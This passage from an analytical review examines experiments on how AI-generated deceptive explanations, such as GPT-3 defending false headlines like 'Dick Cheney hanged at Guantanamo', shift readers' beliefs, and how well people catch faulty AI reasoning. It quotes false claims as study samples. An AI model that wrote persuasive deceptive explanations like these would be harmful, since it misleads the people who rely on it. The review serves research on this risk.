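| Michelle Obama thinks she and her husband deserve Supreme Court seats | She "made that exact prediction" at a fundraiser | Valid |
| Elon Musk offers to buy and then delete Facebook | He has offered to buy Facebook | Valid |
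| Putin accused of beheading bioweapon engineers in Ukraine | Kyiv accused pro-Russian forces of beheading Ukrainian engineers | Valid |
| Putin bombs Biden-owned villa in Ukraine | Bombs hit a highway near the village where Biden has a villa | Valid |
| Planned Parenthood announced "Abort-a-Palooza" | It announced a bus tour for an abortion campaign | Invalid |
| Michelle Obama files for divorce | A quotation about Hillary Clinton's candidacy | Invalid |
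| Biden administration begs Trump for nuclear codes | Trump's campaign said Biden was hiding from his record | Invalid |
| Dick Cheney hanged at Guantanamo Bay | There is a photo of the execution with his name in the caption | Invalid |
| Anthony Fauci awarded Nobel Peace Prize | His research on HIV won him an honor | Invalid |
| Military: Biden has no nuclear launch codes | Biden has no access to the procedures for ordering a strike | Invalid |
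| Pfizer confirms vaccinated people can "shed" spike proteins | A health agency's remark about vaccinated people who spread measles | Invalid |

The paper defines a valid explanation as one whose truth guarantees the truth of the verdict. On a strict reading, none of the four texts coded as valid meets this definition. Bombs can hit a highway near a village without hitting a villa. The Musk text does not mention deleting Facebook, and the text about beheadings mentions neither Putin nor bioweapons. The Cheney text, coded as invalid, arguably comes closer, because a photo of his execution would mean that he had been executed.

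The trivia codes have the same problem. For the false claim that SOS stands for "Save Our Ship", GPT-3 wrote that the letters, "standing for Save Our Ship", have been in use since at least World War I. For the false claim that a cross between a horse and a zebra is a "Hobra", it wrote that geneticists call the animal a Hobra. The researchers coded both texts as invalid, but the SOS text repeats the claim it is meant to support, and the Hobra text nearly does. An argument that assumes its own conclusion is useless, but it is logically valid, since its premise can't be true while its conclusion is false. The researchers did code another text as valid when it supported the claim that Meryl Streep has won no Academy Awards by repeating it.

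Relevance separates the two groups of headline texts better than logic does. All four texts coded valid are about the event in the headline, while three of the seven coded invalid are about something else (Clinton's candidacy, Biden's record and measles). A summary on the project's website, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), explains "logically invalid" as "unrelated to the news title". That is a much looser standard than the one in the paper, and it may describe the texts better. The experiment may therefore show that people give less weight to irrelevant reasons. This would be less surprising than sensitivity to logical form, and we would learn little from it about arguments that stay on the subject but contain a subtle gap.

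GPT-3 was the most advanced language model available at the time of the experiment, and its explanations sometimes strayed from the headline. Danry and colleagues expect newer models to write more persuasive deceptive explanations. A newer model would probably not defend a claim about Pfizer's vaccine with a remark about measles, so its invalid arguments would be harder to recognize than most of those in this experiment.

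### Different headlines for valid and invalid texts

Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, either valid or invalid, so any difference in ratings between the two groups could come from the headlines themselves. The claim that Elon Musk offered to buy Facebook, for example, seems easier to believe than the claim that the United States hanged a former vice president at Guantanamo Bay. If people already found the four headlines with valid explanations more plausible, those headlines would have received higher ratings regardless of what GPT-3 wrote.

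Comparing the honest texts does not remove this problem and may make it worse. The headlines about Musk and about the Obamas' Supreme Court ambitions both had a valid deceptive text and an invalid honest one. If people simply found these two headlines more believable than the other nine, ratings would be higher for valid than for invalid deceptive texts, and higher for invalid than for valid honest ones. These two differences make up the 0.35, and they would appear even if nobody paid attention to logic.

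The regression used people's final ratings. Subtracting each person's first rating would remove much of the difference in plausibility, although a headline that starts near the bottom of the scale may also be harder to move. Anyone could try this with the raw ratings, texts and analysis code that Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues provide in *deceptive-ai*, a public repository. In a cleaner experiment, readers would be randomly assigned a valid or an invalid defense of the same false headline, with the two defenses matched for length and relevance.

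The four valid and seven invalid texts may not represent valid and invalid arguments in general. More participants would not have helped much, because hundreds of people rated each headline, which was enough to measure the average response to each text fairly precisely. Danry and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for repeated ratings of the same headline, but such adjustments tend to leave them too small when there are so few headlines. A p-value of 0.02 is therefore not strong evidence here.

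### How well the reasons seem to support the verdict

Only the 2024 preprint reports how other features of the deceptive texts related to changes in belief. Danry and colleagues ran these analyses after seeing the main results. They used GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to split each explanation into premises and give each premise two scores from 0 to 1: how likely someone would be to perceive it as true, and how likely the general public would be to believe that it supported the verdict. They then averaged each score across a text's premises and entered the averages in a regression along with the number of premises.

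The table below shows how a one-unit increase in each feature related to the change in belief. Each number in the "true" columns is the sum of two coefficients. More persuasive deceptive texts raise belief in false statements and lower belief in true ones, so a feature that helps deception should have positive numbers in the "false" columns and negative numbers in the "true" ones.

| Feature of the deceptive text | False headlines | True headlines | False trivia | True trivia |
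|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived support for the verdict (0 to 1) | 1.26 | −0.10 | 0.73 | −0.30 |
| Perceived truth of the premises (0 to 1) | −0.79 | 0.02 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Number of premises | −0.13 | −0.03 | 0.24 | −0.30 |

Perceived support has the clearest relationship with belief. On false headlines, its coefficient is 1.26 (p < 0.001), so a text that scored 0.8 instead of 0.6 was associated with about a quarter of a point more belief. The coefficient is also significant for false trivia (p < 0.01). Danry and colleagues report a similar effect on true headlines, with a coefficient of −1.36, but this is again an interaction term. Adding it to 1.26 gives −0.10, so the relationship on true headlines is close to zero.

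Like the validity result, this suggests that support for the verdict matters when the headline is false. Both analyses of false headlines use the same 11 deceptive texts, so this result does not independently confirm the other. GPT-4's score is also close to a prediction of persuasiveness. Its prompt included the headline and the verdict, so it may have given higher scores when the headline itself was easy to believe. No human reader rated how well the reasons supported the verdict.

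The perceived truth of the premises had no significant relationship with belief, but the estimate is too imprecise to conclude that people don't care whether the reasons sound true. For false headlines, its standard error is 0.48, so the data are compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a slight positive one.

Each additional premise was associated with 0.13 points less belief in false headlines (p < 0.05). For trivia, more premises were associated with more persuasion. This association is not significant for false trivia, but the difference between true and false trivia is significant. If readers used the number of reasons as a peripheral cue, more premises should have increased persuasion for both headlines and trivia. The associations may have opposite signs because of the particular texts, since the regression estimates three features from only 11 false headlines.

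### Word count and reading ease

A second regression covered word count and reading ease, a 100-point score on which higher numbers mean simpler text. For false headlines, neither feature was significantly related to belief.

The preprint is inconsistent about how the length of deceptive explanations affected belief in true headlines. Its text gives a coefficient of +0.03 per word (p = 0.004), which would mean that longer explanations left people believing true headlines more, and suggests that explanations that are too long backfire. But the matching entry in the regression table appears to be −0.03, which would mean the opposite. The preprint later describes longer explanations as a trick for making people believe true news less, which fits the negative coefficient.

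The disagreement matters a great deal for a text with 20 extra words. If the +0.03 is right, those words would raise belief in a true headline by 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 points, undoing much of the deception. If the table is right, the −0.03 is an interaction term, to which one must add the 0.01 for false headlines:

20 × (0.01 − 0.03) = −0.4 points

The longer text would then be considerably more deceptive. Because the coefficients are rounded to two decimals, the result could be anywhere from −0.2 to −0.6. The trivia results support the table's sign. Read the same way, they imply that 20 extra words raised belief in false statements by 0.6 points and lowered belief in true ones by 0.4.

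Greater reading ease was associated with slightly lower belief in true headlines, by about 0.01 points for each point on the reading-ease scale (p = 0.05). A 20-point increase in reading ease corresponds to a drop in belief of about 0.2 points, so simpler deceptive texts may have been a little more persuasive. The result could well be due to chance, because the p-value is so close to the usual threshold and several features were tested.

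The deceptive explanations of headlines ranged from about a dozen words to fewer than fifty. Even if a relationship found within that range has the right sign, it can't be extended to the multi-paragraph answers people often get from chatbots.

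## Why readers catch some invalid arguments and miss others

In the headline experiment, invalid defenses of false headlines seemed to persuade people a little less than valid ones (the 0.35-point effect), perhaps because some readers noticed a flaw. To check for one, a reader has to separate the premises from the verdict, assume the premises are all true, and ask whether the verdict could still be false. If it could, the argument is invalid.

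The vaccine argument that Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot giving makes a good test case. It has three premises:

1. Making vaccines involves freeze-drying and chromatography.
2. Both processes give off carbon monoxide.
3. The carbon monoxide adds to greenhouse gas emissions.

The verdict is that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. If all three premises are true, vaccine production contributes something to warming. But power stations, cars and cattle also contribute, and any of these could contribute far more. The verdict could therefore be false even if the premises are true, so the argument is invalid.

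Readers don't need to know chemistry to see the flaw, but they do need to notice the word "leading". Someone who takes the headline to mean only that making vaccines harms the climate will think the argument is valid. Whether the two processes really give off carbon monoxide is a separate question, which readers can't answer from the text.

Supposing the premises true is harder than it sounds, because people find it difficult to ignore what they already think of the conclusion.

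### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The standard measurements come from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). In three experiments, 120 students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England judged whether a conclusion had to be true if the information they had read was true. Most of them read passages of about 80 words that contained the two premises among other sentences.

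One pair of premises was that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. Everyone knows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow from the premises, because both could be true even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

The table shows how many students accepted each kind of argument. The last column weights the experiments by their number of participants.

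| Conclusion | Argument | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | Valid | 92% | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Believable | Invalid | 92% | 66% | 67% | 71% |
| Unbelievable | Valid | 46% | 62% | 53% | 56% |
| Unbelievable | Invalid | 8% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

The acceptance rate was 46 points higher for valid arguments than for invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but less than 20 points higher when it was believable. People can evidently detect invalid arguments, but they do so mostly when they don't believe the conclusion.

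Psychologists disagree about why people catch some invalid arguments and miss others. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main accounts in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The "selective scrutiny" account is that people check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The "misinterpreted necessity" account is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow. The premises of an invalid argument often neither prove nor rule out its conclusion, and people may then feel entitled to go by what they believe. Evans and colleagues add that the materials in their own study may have contributed to their results. Other students had rated the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point believability scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle, so belief may have pushed people more strongly to accept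 believable conclusions than to reject unbelievable ones.

Evans and colleagues also recorded 48 of the students thinking aloud. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, students who mentioned only the conclusion rejected the argument 70% of the time, compared with 30% for those who worked from the premises to the conclusion. Under selective scrutiny, people should talk about the premises more when they doubt the conclusion. The share who mentioned only the conclusion fell from 43% when it was believable to 38% when it was unbelievable, which is too little to explain the large differences in acceptance.

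Even students who worked from the premises accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

AI explanations often put the verdict first, as GPT-3's did in the headline experiment ("This is TRUE because…"). That order may encourage people to start from the conclusion, and students in the Plymouth study who did so showed more belief bias. But the students chose their own approach, so those who started from the premises may have shown less bias because they were more careful.

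People seem to register a conflict between logic and belief even when they go with belief. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when the two conflicted. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* presents the time people spend looking at each part of an argument as evidence that they process logic and belief in parallel, then need extra time to resolve the conflict.

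### Does belief bias explain the headline results?

Belief bias may explain why invalidity mattered for false headlines but not for true ones. A deceptive explanation of a false headline argues for something people doubt, so they may look harder for a flaw. Average belief in the false headlines started at about 2.0 on the five-point scale, halfway between the midpoint and "definitely false", so they were at least as hard to believe as the unbelievable conclusions in Plymouth.

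A deceptive explanation of a true headline argues that the headline is false. Belief in true headlines started at about 3.3, so people on average leaned only slightly against that conclusion and had less reason to scrutinize the argument.

The honest explanations allow a further test because they argue for conclusions that people already tended to accept. In the table, belief that a headline is false equals 6 minus belief that it is true. The last column shows how much less persuasive invalid explanations were than valid ones, in points on the belief scale.

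| Explanation | Argues that the headline is | Belief in that conclusion at the start | Persuasion lost through invalidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, false headline | True | 2.0 | 0.23 |
| Deceptive, true headline | False | 2.7 | −0.02 |
| Honest, true headline | True | 3.3 | −0.02 |
| Honest, false headline | False | 4.0 | 0.12 |

If belief bias were the explanation, the losses should shrink from the top row to the bottom. The largest loss is in the top row, as expected, but the second largest, 0.12, is for the most believable conclusion. Its standard error is 0.09, so it could be chance. Taken at face value, though, the figures suggest that validity mattered for false headlines whichever side the explanation took, which points to something about those headlines and texts rather than to belief.

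The trivia results fit belief bias better. Some of the false trivia statements, such as that SOS stands for "Save Our Ship", are popular misconceptions, so people had little reason to resist an argument for them. Invalid deceptive explanations of false trivia scored only 0.04 points lower than valid ones.

The tasks in the two experiments also differed. The Plymouth students had to say whether a conclusion followed, so relying on their own beliefs was a mistake. Danry and colleagues asked participants how true a headline was, and it is reasonable to use prior knowledge to answer that. Belief bias is a plausible reason for the difference between true and false headlines, but the headline data barely support it.

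### Invalid arguments as weak evidence

Strict validity is a demanding standard for everyday reasoning. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007) that many textbook fallacies are invalid arguments that still provide some evidence. The amount depends on their content. "Nobody has found side effects, so the drug is safe" is a weak argument after one small trial and a strong one after fifty large trials, although its form is the same.

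Hahn and Oaksford measure the strength of an argument with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

odds of the claim afterward = odds before × (probability of the reason if the claim is true ÷ probability of the reason if the claim is false)

GPT-3 supported the headline that Putin had bombed Biden's villa in Ukraine with a report that bombs had hit a nearby highway. Suppose a reader gives the headline a 2% chance of being true and thinks such a report would be 20 times as likely if the villa had been bombed than if it hadn't. The odds rise from 1:49 to 20:49, or about 29%. The argument is invalid, but someone who believed the report would be right to take the headline more seriously.

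To defend the claim that Pfizer had confirmed the "shedding" of spike proteins, GPT-3 cited a health agency's remark about measles. The agency would have been about as likely to make that remark whether or not the claim was true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the remark shouldn't change a reader's belief in the claim.

Danry and colleagues coded the villa text as valid and the measles text as invalid. Neither is logically valid, but they differ in strength as evidence, so the Bayesian account explains those codes better than logic does. It doesn't explain the invalid code for the text about a photo of Dick Cheney's execution, since such a photo would be very strong evidence.

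The account also explains why circular arguments are useless. Repeating that SOS stands for "Save Our Ship" gives the reader no evidence beyond the speaker's word.

A reader who insisted on strict validity would have to reject most explanations, including honest ones. The headline experiment used a looser standard, but honest and deceptive explanations met it equally often, so a participant who accepted only the verdicts with valid explanations would have been right half the time. A more useful test is how much more likely the reason would be if the verdict were true than if it were false.

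One objection to the Bayesian account is that it is hard to refute, because almost any response to an argument looks rational if the reader started with suitable probabilities. Experimenters therefore have to measure those probabilities separately. The account also describes how far a reason should move someone who accepts it, so a reader who trusts an invented news report will update as much as if the report were real.

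### Irrelevant reasons, broken steps and false premises

Bad explanations can fail in three ways, which differ in how visible they are.

| Failure | Example | What a reader needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant reason | A remark about measles as proof of a claim about Pfizer's vaccine | The text |
| Broken step | A unit conversion that uses the wrong number | The text, and the effort of redoing each step |
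| False premise | The Empire State Building has only 44 elevators, so it doesn't have more than 70 | Knowledge from outside the text |

Readers spot an irrelevant reason most easily, because they only have to check whether it is about the same subject as the verdict. A broken step takes more work to find. For example, a solution might calculate the area of a bathroom floor that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with six-inch tiles. It multiplies 60 inches by 120 inches to get 7,200 square inches, then divides by 12 to get 600 square feet. Every sentence is relevant and most of the arithmetic is right, but a square foot contains 144 square inches, so the answer should be 50 square feet.

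Checking an argument's logic doesn't protect readers against a false premise, because the test for validity assumes the premises are true. The elevator argument passes this test. A reader who checked only the logic might even trust the explanation more because it passed. Training in logic, which Danry and colleagues recommend, could therefore help people spot irrelevant reasons and faulty steps while leaving them just as vulnerable to invented facts.

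Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, using AI systems in place of readers. They had models rewrite explanations and tested whether this helped three small language models tell right answers from wrong ones. The score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and guessing would earn 50 out of 100.

In one method, the rewriting model compared an explanation with other attempts at the same question and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised the score on mathematics problems in all six comparisons, by 2 to 8 points. On factual questions, the change ranged from −7 to +4 points. Factual explanations improved consistently, by 3 to 9 points, only when a stronger model checked each claim and the rewrite flagged the doubtful ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because calculations and deductions contain internal signs of error,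 whereas each factual claim has to be checked against something else.

### How often readers find the faulty step

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students at two American universities check step-by-step solutions to grade-school word problems. Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained an error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a bad unit conversion. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, where it went wrong.

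Students who read the solutions as ordinary text judged 73.5% of them correctly and located the faulty step 66.1% of the time. The 73.5% is less impressive than it looks, because calling every solution wrong would have scored 90%. These students missed between 18% and 29% of the flawed solutions, depending on how they judged the correct one. They were college students checking children's mathematics with no time limit, and they knew to look for errors.

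Other students saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram, with a summary of the problem and a color for each quantity. They judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly and located the faulty step 85.2% of the time, so text readers could probably have found many of the errors they missed. However, Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy, locating errors and time taken, so at least two of the three values are probably misprints. Their separate comparison of the diagram with plain text shows a clear difference in accuracy (p = 0.003).

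People who are not looking for errors probably find fewer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, about seven in ten readers accepted a wrong answer even when its explanation visibly contradicted itself.

Reading the reasoning may add little for people who can judge the answer without it. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 university students to judge answers to competition-level mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and all the students had passed a screening test in checking such solutions. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that reading the reasoning helped the students catch errors they would otherwise have missed.

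Inattention doesn't seem to explain all the mistakes people make. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 70 people the same everyday reasoning problems twice, and accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. Random slips would not repeat like this, although a habitually careless person might do badly both times.

A faulty step also doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that a model's reasoning trace can read like a derivation without describing the computation that led to the answer. A model can therefore give a bad argument for a correct answer, and a reader who rejects every answer with flawed reasoning will reject some correct ones.

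### Specialists reading proofs

Mathematicians find many errors in AI-written proofs, but how many they miss is harder to learn. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research. In the project's second round, two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. They found 24 distinct errors in 13 of 16 proofs, not counting the proofs from one system, which were full of errors.

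That count leaves out any error that no referee noticed. Comparing the errors each referee found independently would give a rough estimate of how many they all missed, since heavy overlap would suggest that few remained. The figure of 13 out of 16 is also not a typical error rate, because no leading model could solve these problems when the project released them.

There are hints that experts overlook details. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models, and concluded that the grader may catch fine points that human graders miss, though it sometimes missed high-level logical errors.

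Specialists do well when they are told where the suspected error is. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. Two of the researchers, both with mathematical training, checked them and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a longer one in Thomas Heath's edition and objected to a missing case that the proposition, as stated, did not require. These figures measure how well people confirm errors, which is easier than finding them unaided.

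Proofs with subtle gaps can look impressive. In one example from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Google's Gemini built an elaborate argument about paths but never checked that the paths did not cross, which the proof required. An automatic grader gave such proofs too much credit because they seemed complete or sophisticated. Human experts had marked them down, so people with enough training and time could see the gaps. The grader scored 10.8% of solutions more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low, so it wasn't lenient in general.

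### Are wrong explanations getting harder to fault?

Some AI errors were still obvious to specialists in 2025. Human graders for *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, judged that 10% of the models' solutions fundamentally misunderstood mathematical concepts. The models almost never left a problem unanswered, and often produced a convincing but incorrect proof instead. Newer models may make such obvious errors less often.

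Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that errors become harder to spot as models improve. They had three small language models rate wrong answers from seven models, first without the explanation and then with it. Among the wrong answers that the raters first rejected on a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they still rejected 66% to 84% of those from the three weakest models after seeing the explanation, but only 20% to 57% of those from the other four.

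This pattern had an exception in competition mathematics, where raters rejected wrong answers from Llama 4 Maverick, one of the more accurate models, about as often as those from the weak models.

Several things besides more convincing reasoning could produce this pattern:

- Better models make their mistakes on harder questions, where any rater would struggle.
- Some of the models made very few mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of the competition problems right, which leaves about three wrong answers out of 200.
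- On the multiple-choice tests, a program marked a response wrong if it could not find a letter in it. Some of the "errors" that raters accepted may have been correct answers in an unexpected format.

The raters could also reason in writing before judging an answer without an explanation, but had to judge explained answers immediately. This difference may have made the explanations look more misleading than they were, although it applied to weak and strong models alike.

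Training seems to have a similar effect within a single model. Zhu and colleagues tested Tulu 3.1, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics before and after a stage of training that rewards responses people prefer. Before that stage, raters who saw the model's explanation caught 72% of the wrong answers that had fooled them without it. Afterward, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made bad explanations more fluent and so removed clues to the errors. But the model's accuracy also rose from 66% to 82%, so the remaining errors were probably harder ones.

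All these ratings came from language models. A better test would give the same human readers wrong explanations from weak and strong models on the same questions, so that neither the readers nor question difficulty could account for the difference.

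## Length

Danry and colleagues could only look for associations with word count, because nobody had controlled the length of GPT-3's explanations. Steyvers and colleagues controlled length by having language models give a long explanation, a short one or none for the same answer, and then asked people how likely the answer was to be correct.

### One answer in nine versions

Of the 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States, 122 read the models' ordinary explanations and the other 179 were in the experiment on length. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a word or two. The researchers picked questions on which the models' internal confidence ranged from low to high, so the models got many wrong. GPT-3.5 answered 55% correctly, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o 63%.

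Each model had to say whether it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer and explain why. The models wrote the long version with no instruction about length. For the short version, the researchers asked them to use as few words as possible. For the third version, the researchers removed the reasons and left a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The table gives the median number of words.

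| Model and task | Long | Short | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 95 | 24 | 9 |

Each participant rated 40 answers and saw only one version of each. Across participants, every question appeared about equally often in all nine versions, so a difference between long and short explanations can't come from the questions.

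### More confidence, the same discrimination

People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no reasons, and more confident still with a long explanation. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, was over 100 for the first comparison and 25 for the second. Researchers usually call anything above 10 strong evidence. The second comparison is the better test of length because the first also changes whether the answer includes any reasons.

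Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons, where 0.5 is guessing. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference. Steyvers and colleagues do not report the rise in confidence separately for wrong answers, but the AUC should have gone up if long explanations had raised confidence much more for right answers than for wrong ones.

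Both figures are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 that people achieved with the models' ordinary explanations, likely because the researchers varied the stated confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. Many wrong answers therefore came with "I am sure" and many right ones with "I am not sure", which would make ratings less accurate.

The long and short versions also differed in content. In one physics question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, so the carts then have the same velocity. GPT-3.5's long "not sure" explanation raised a doubt about the direction of motion but concluded that the carts "would indeed have the same velocity". Its short one said that the velocities might differ and ended by naming a different option as correct, which would give readers good reason to trust the answer less, regardless of length. This is only one example, but if it was typical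 of the "not sure" explanations, their content accounts for some of the apparent effect of length. Comparing long and short explanations that all began with "I am sure" would largely avoid this problem.

### Length compared with stated confidence

The model's stated certainty affected people's confidence more than length did. Their confidence rose from "not sure" to "somewhat sure", and again from "somewhat sure" to "sure". The Bayes factors for both increases were over 100 in each of the three groups of about 60 people. The Bayes factor for long versus short explanations reached only 25 with all 179 people combined.

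Steyvers and colleagues plot the average ratings without printing the values, but the Bayes factors allow a rough comparison. If the researchers compared each person's average ratings using the test's standard settings, the Bayes factor of 25 for length, from 179 people, implies an average difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The Bayes factors above 100 for stated certainty, from 60 people, imply at least half a standard deviation. If individual differences also follow a bell curve, around 60% of people were more confident with long explanations than with short ones, and at least 69% were more confident after each step up in stated certainty. These figures describe how consistent the effects were across people, but give little indication of how many points the ratings moved.

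Unlike length, stated confidence can be informative if it matches the model's internal probability that its answer is right. The researchers tested this by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose stated confidence matched that probability. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations when the probability was at most 65%, "sure" explanations when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" explanations when it was in between. The table compares these ratings with those for ordinary explanations.

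| Model | AUC, ordinary | AUC, matched | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

The researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on these same ratings, so the improvement is somewhat exaggerated. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still higher than for ordinary explanations. Another 81 people read explanations that a model had rewritten to sound more or less certain, and their ratings improved similarly.

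Participants saw all the wordings, and the researchers matched wording to the model's confidence afterward by discarding ratings. A press statement from the researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), gives the impression that the wording was already matched when participants saw it. People who used a system with matched wording every day might learn that "I am sure" was reliable and respond to it more strongly. Better-matched wording didn't make participants' own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it.

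### Planted errors in short, medium and long texts

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found a different pattern. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 texts written by GPT-5, each a step-by-step analysis of a problem followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. The problems came from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. Eight texts were correct, and the researchers had planted an error in each of the other seven. The texts ran from 42 to 150 words, and they were divided into thirds by length.

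The table gives estimates from their regression, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong texts rejected | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| Right texts accepted | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

Friedman and colleagues predicted that people would do best with texts of medium length, partly because participants in an earlier note-taking experiment got the best test results with a moderate amount of AI help. They suggest there may be a "sweet spot" that gives readers enough reasoning to work with but doesn't overwhelm them.

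The evidence for a peak at medium length is thin. Each problem had a single text, at whatever length GPT-5 happened to write, so the length groups contain different problems. There were only seven wrong texts, an average of two or three per group, so one glaring error among the medium texts could have produced most of the peak. The results for short texts suggest that the problems differed in difficulty, because people accepted the wrong ones slightly more often than the right ones (about 75% against 72%), which brevity alone seems unlikely to cause.

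The intervals are also wide. If the estimates are independent, the gap between medium and short texts is about 2.3 times its standard error, and the gap between medium and long texts is about 1.8 times. Only the drop from medium to long would show that long texts hide errors, and it could easily be due to chance.

The planted errors were also unusual because the researchers left GPT-5's reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion. One problem asked whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies assumes that free speech was not always important to democracy. GPT-5 reasoned that the statement is only about the present and correctly concluded "No". An altered version would keep that reasoning but conclude "Yes". Some participants noticed such mismatches, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

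Unlike most deceptive explanations, these texts contained reasons that contradicted their false verdict, so a longer text gave readers more evidence that the verdict was wrong. The experiment measured how often people notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning above it, and they missed this 46% to 75% of the time. Like Kim and colleagues' result on self-contradictory explanations, this result doesn't show whether a longer false argument is more persuasive than a shorter one.

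### Why a longer explanation might persuade

The increase in confidence that Steyvers and colleagues found could have several causes, which predict different things.

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Readers take length as a sign of effort or knowledge | Extra words help even if they add no reasons |
| Readers count the reasons | Extra reasons help even if they are weak |
| Each reason is another chance to persuade | Extra reasons help if some readers find them good |
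| Readers tire of checking | Wrong answers gain more than right ones |

Simple arithmetic shows how additional chances could matter. If each reason has a probability p of convincing a reader, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n reasons succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reason has a 10% chance of convincing a reader, three reasons convince 27% of readers and nine convince 61%. But each reason in a false explanation also gives the reader another chance to notice a mistake. A reader with a 10% chance of spotting a flaw in each of nine reasons has a 61% chance of spotting at least one. Whether more reasons help a false explanation therefore depends on how much readers know and how they react to finding one bad reason among several good ones. Differences in either might be why extra premises seemed to help GPT-3's deceptive explanations of trivia but not of headlines.

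Fatigue is the least likely explanation for the results of Steyvers and colleagues, because their long explanations take perhaps half a minute to read. If people had stopped checking partway through, they should have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures this ability, was slightly lower for long explanations, but the Bayes factor favored no difference. Fatigue could matter more for an answer of several pages, but Palod and colleagues' comparison of full reasoning traces with summaries was too small to show whether it does. Friedman and colleagues note that their own experiment cannot separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the time and effort of reading it.

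### Counting arguments or weighing them

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested whether people count arguments. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a set of lecture slides (Petty, 2020), describes one of their experiments. Students read a proposal to raise tuition fees at either their own university or a distant but similar one. The text contained three strong arguments, three weak arguments, or all six.

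Students who read about their own university judged the proposal by the quality of the arguments. Those who read about a distant one counted the arguments and inferred, in Petty's words, that "More is Better". Adding three weak arguments to three strong ones made the text more persuasive to them.

This result is hard to explain as the effect of having more chances to persuade. If weak arguments worked by occasionally convincing someone, they should also have helped with students who had a stake in the issue and were reading closely. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that weak arguments dilute the strong ones for such readers, and later experiments have given it some support.

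*Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) reports that in a second experiment from 1984, people who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. The finding hasn't always held up. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes another comparison of nine arguments with three, in which some students could vote on their own final exam questions, to make sure that they cared about the issue. The arguments were of moderate quality, and their number had no significant overall effect.

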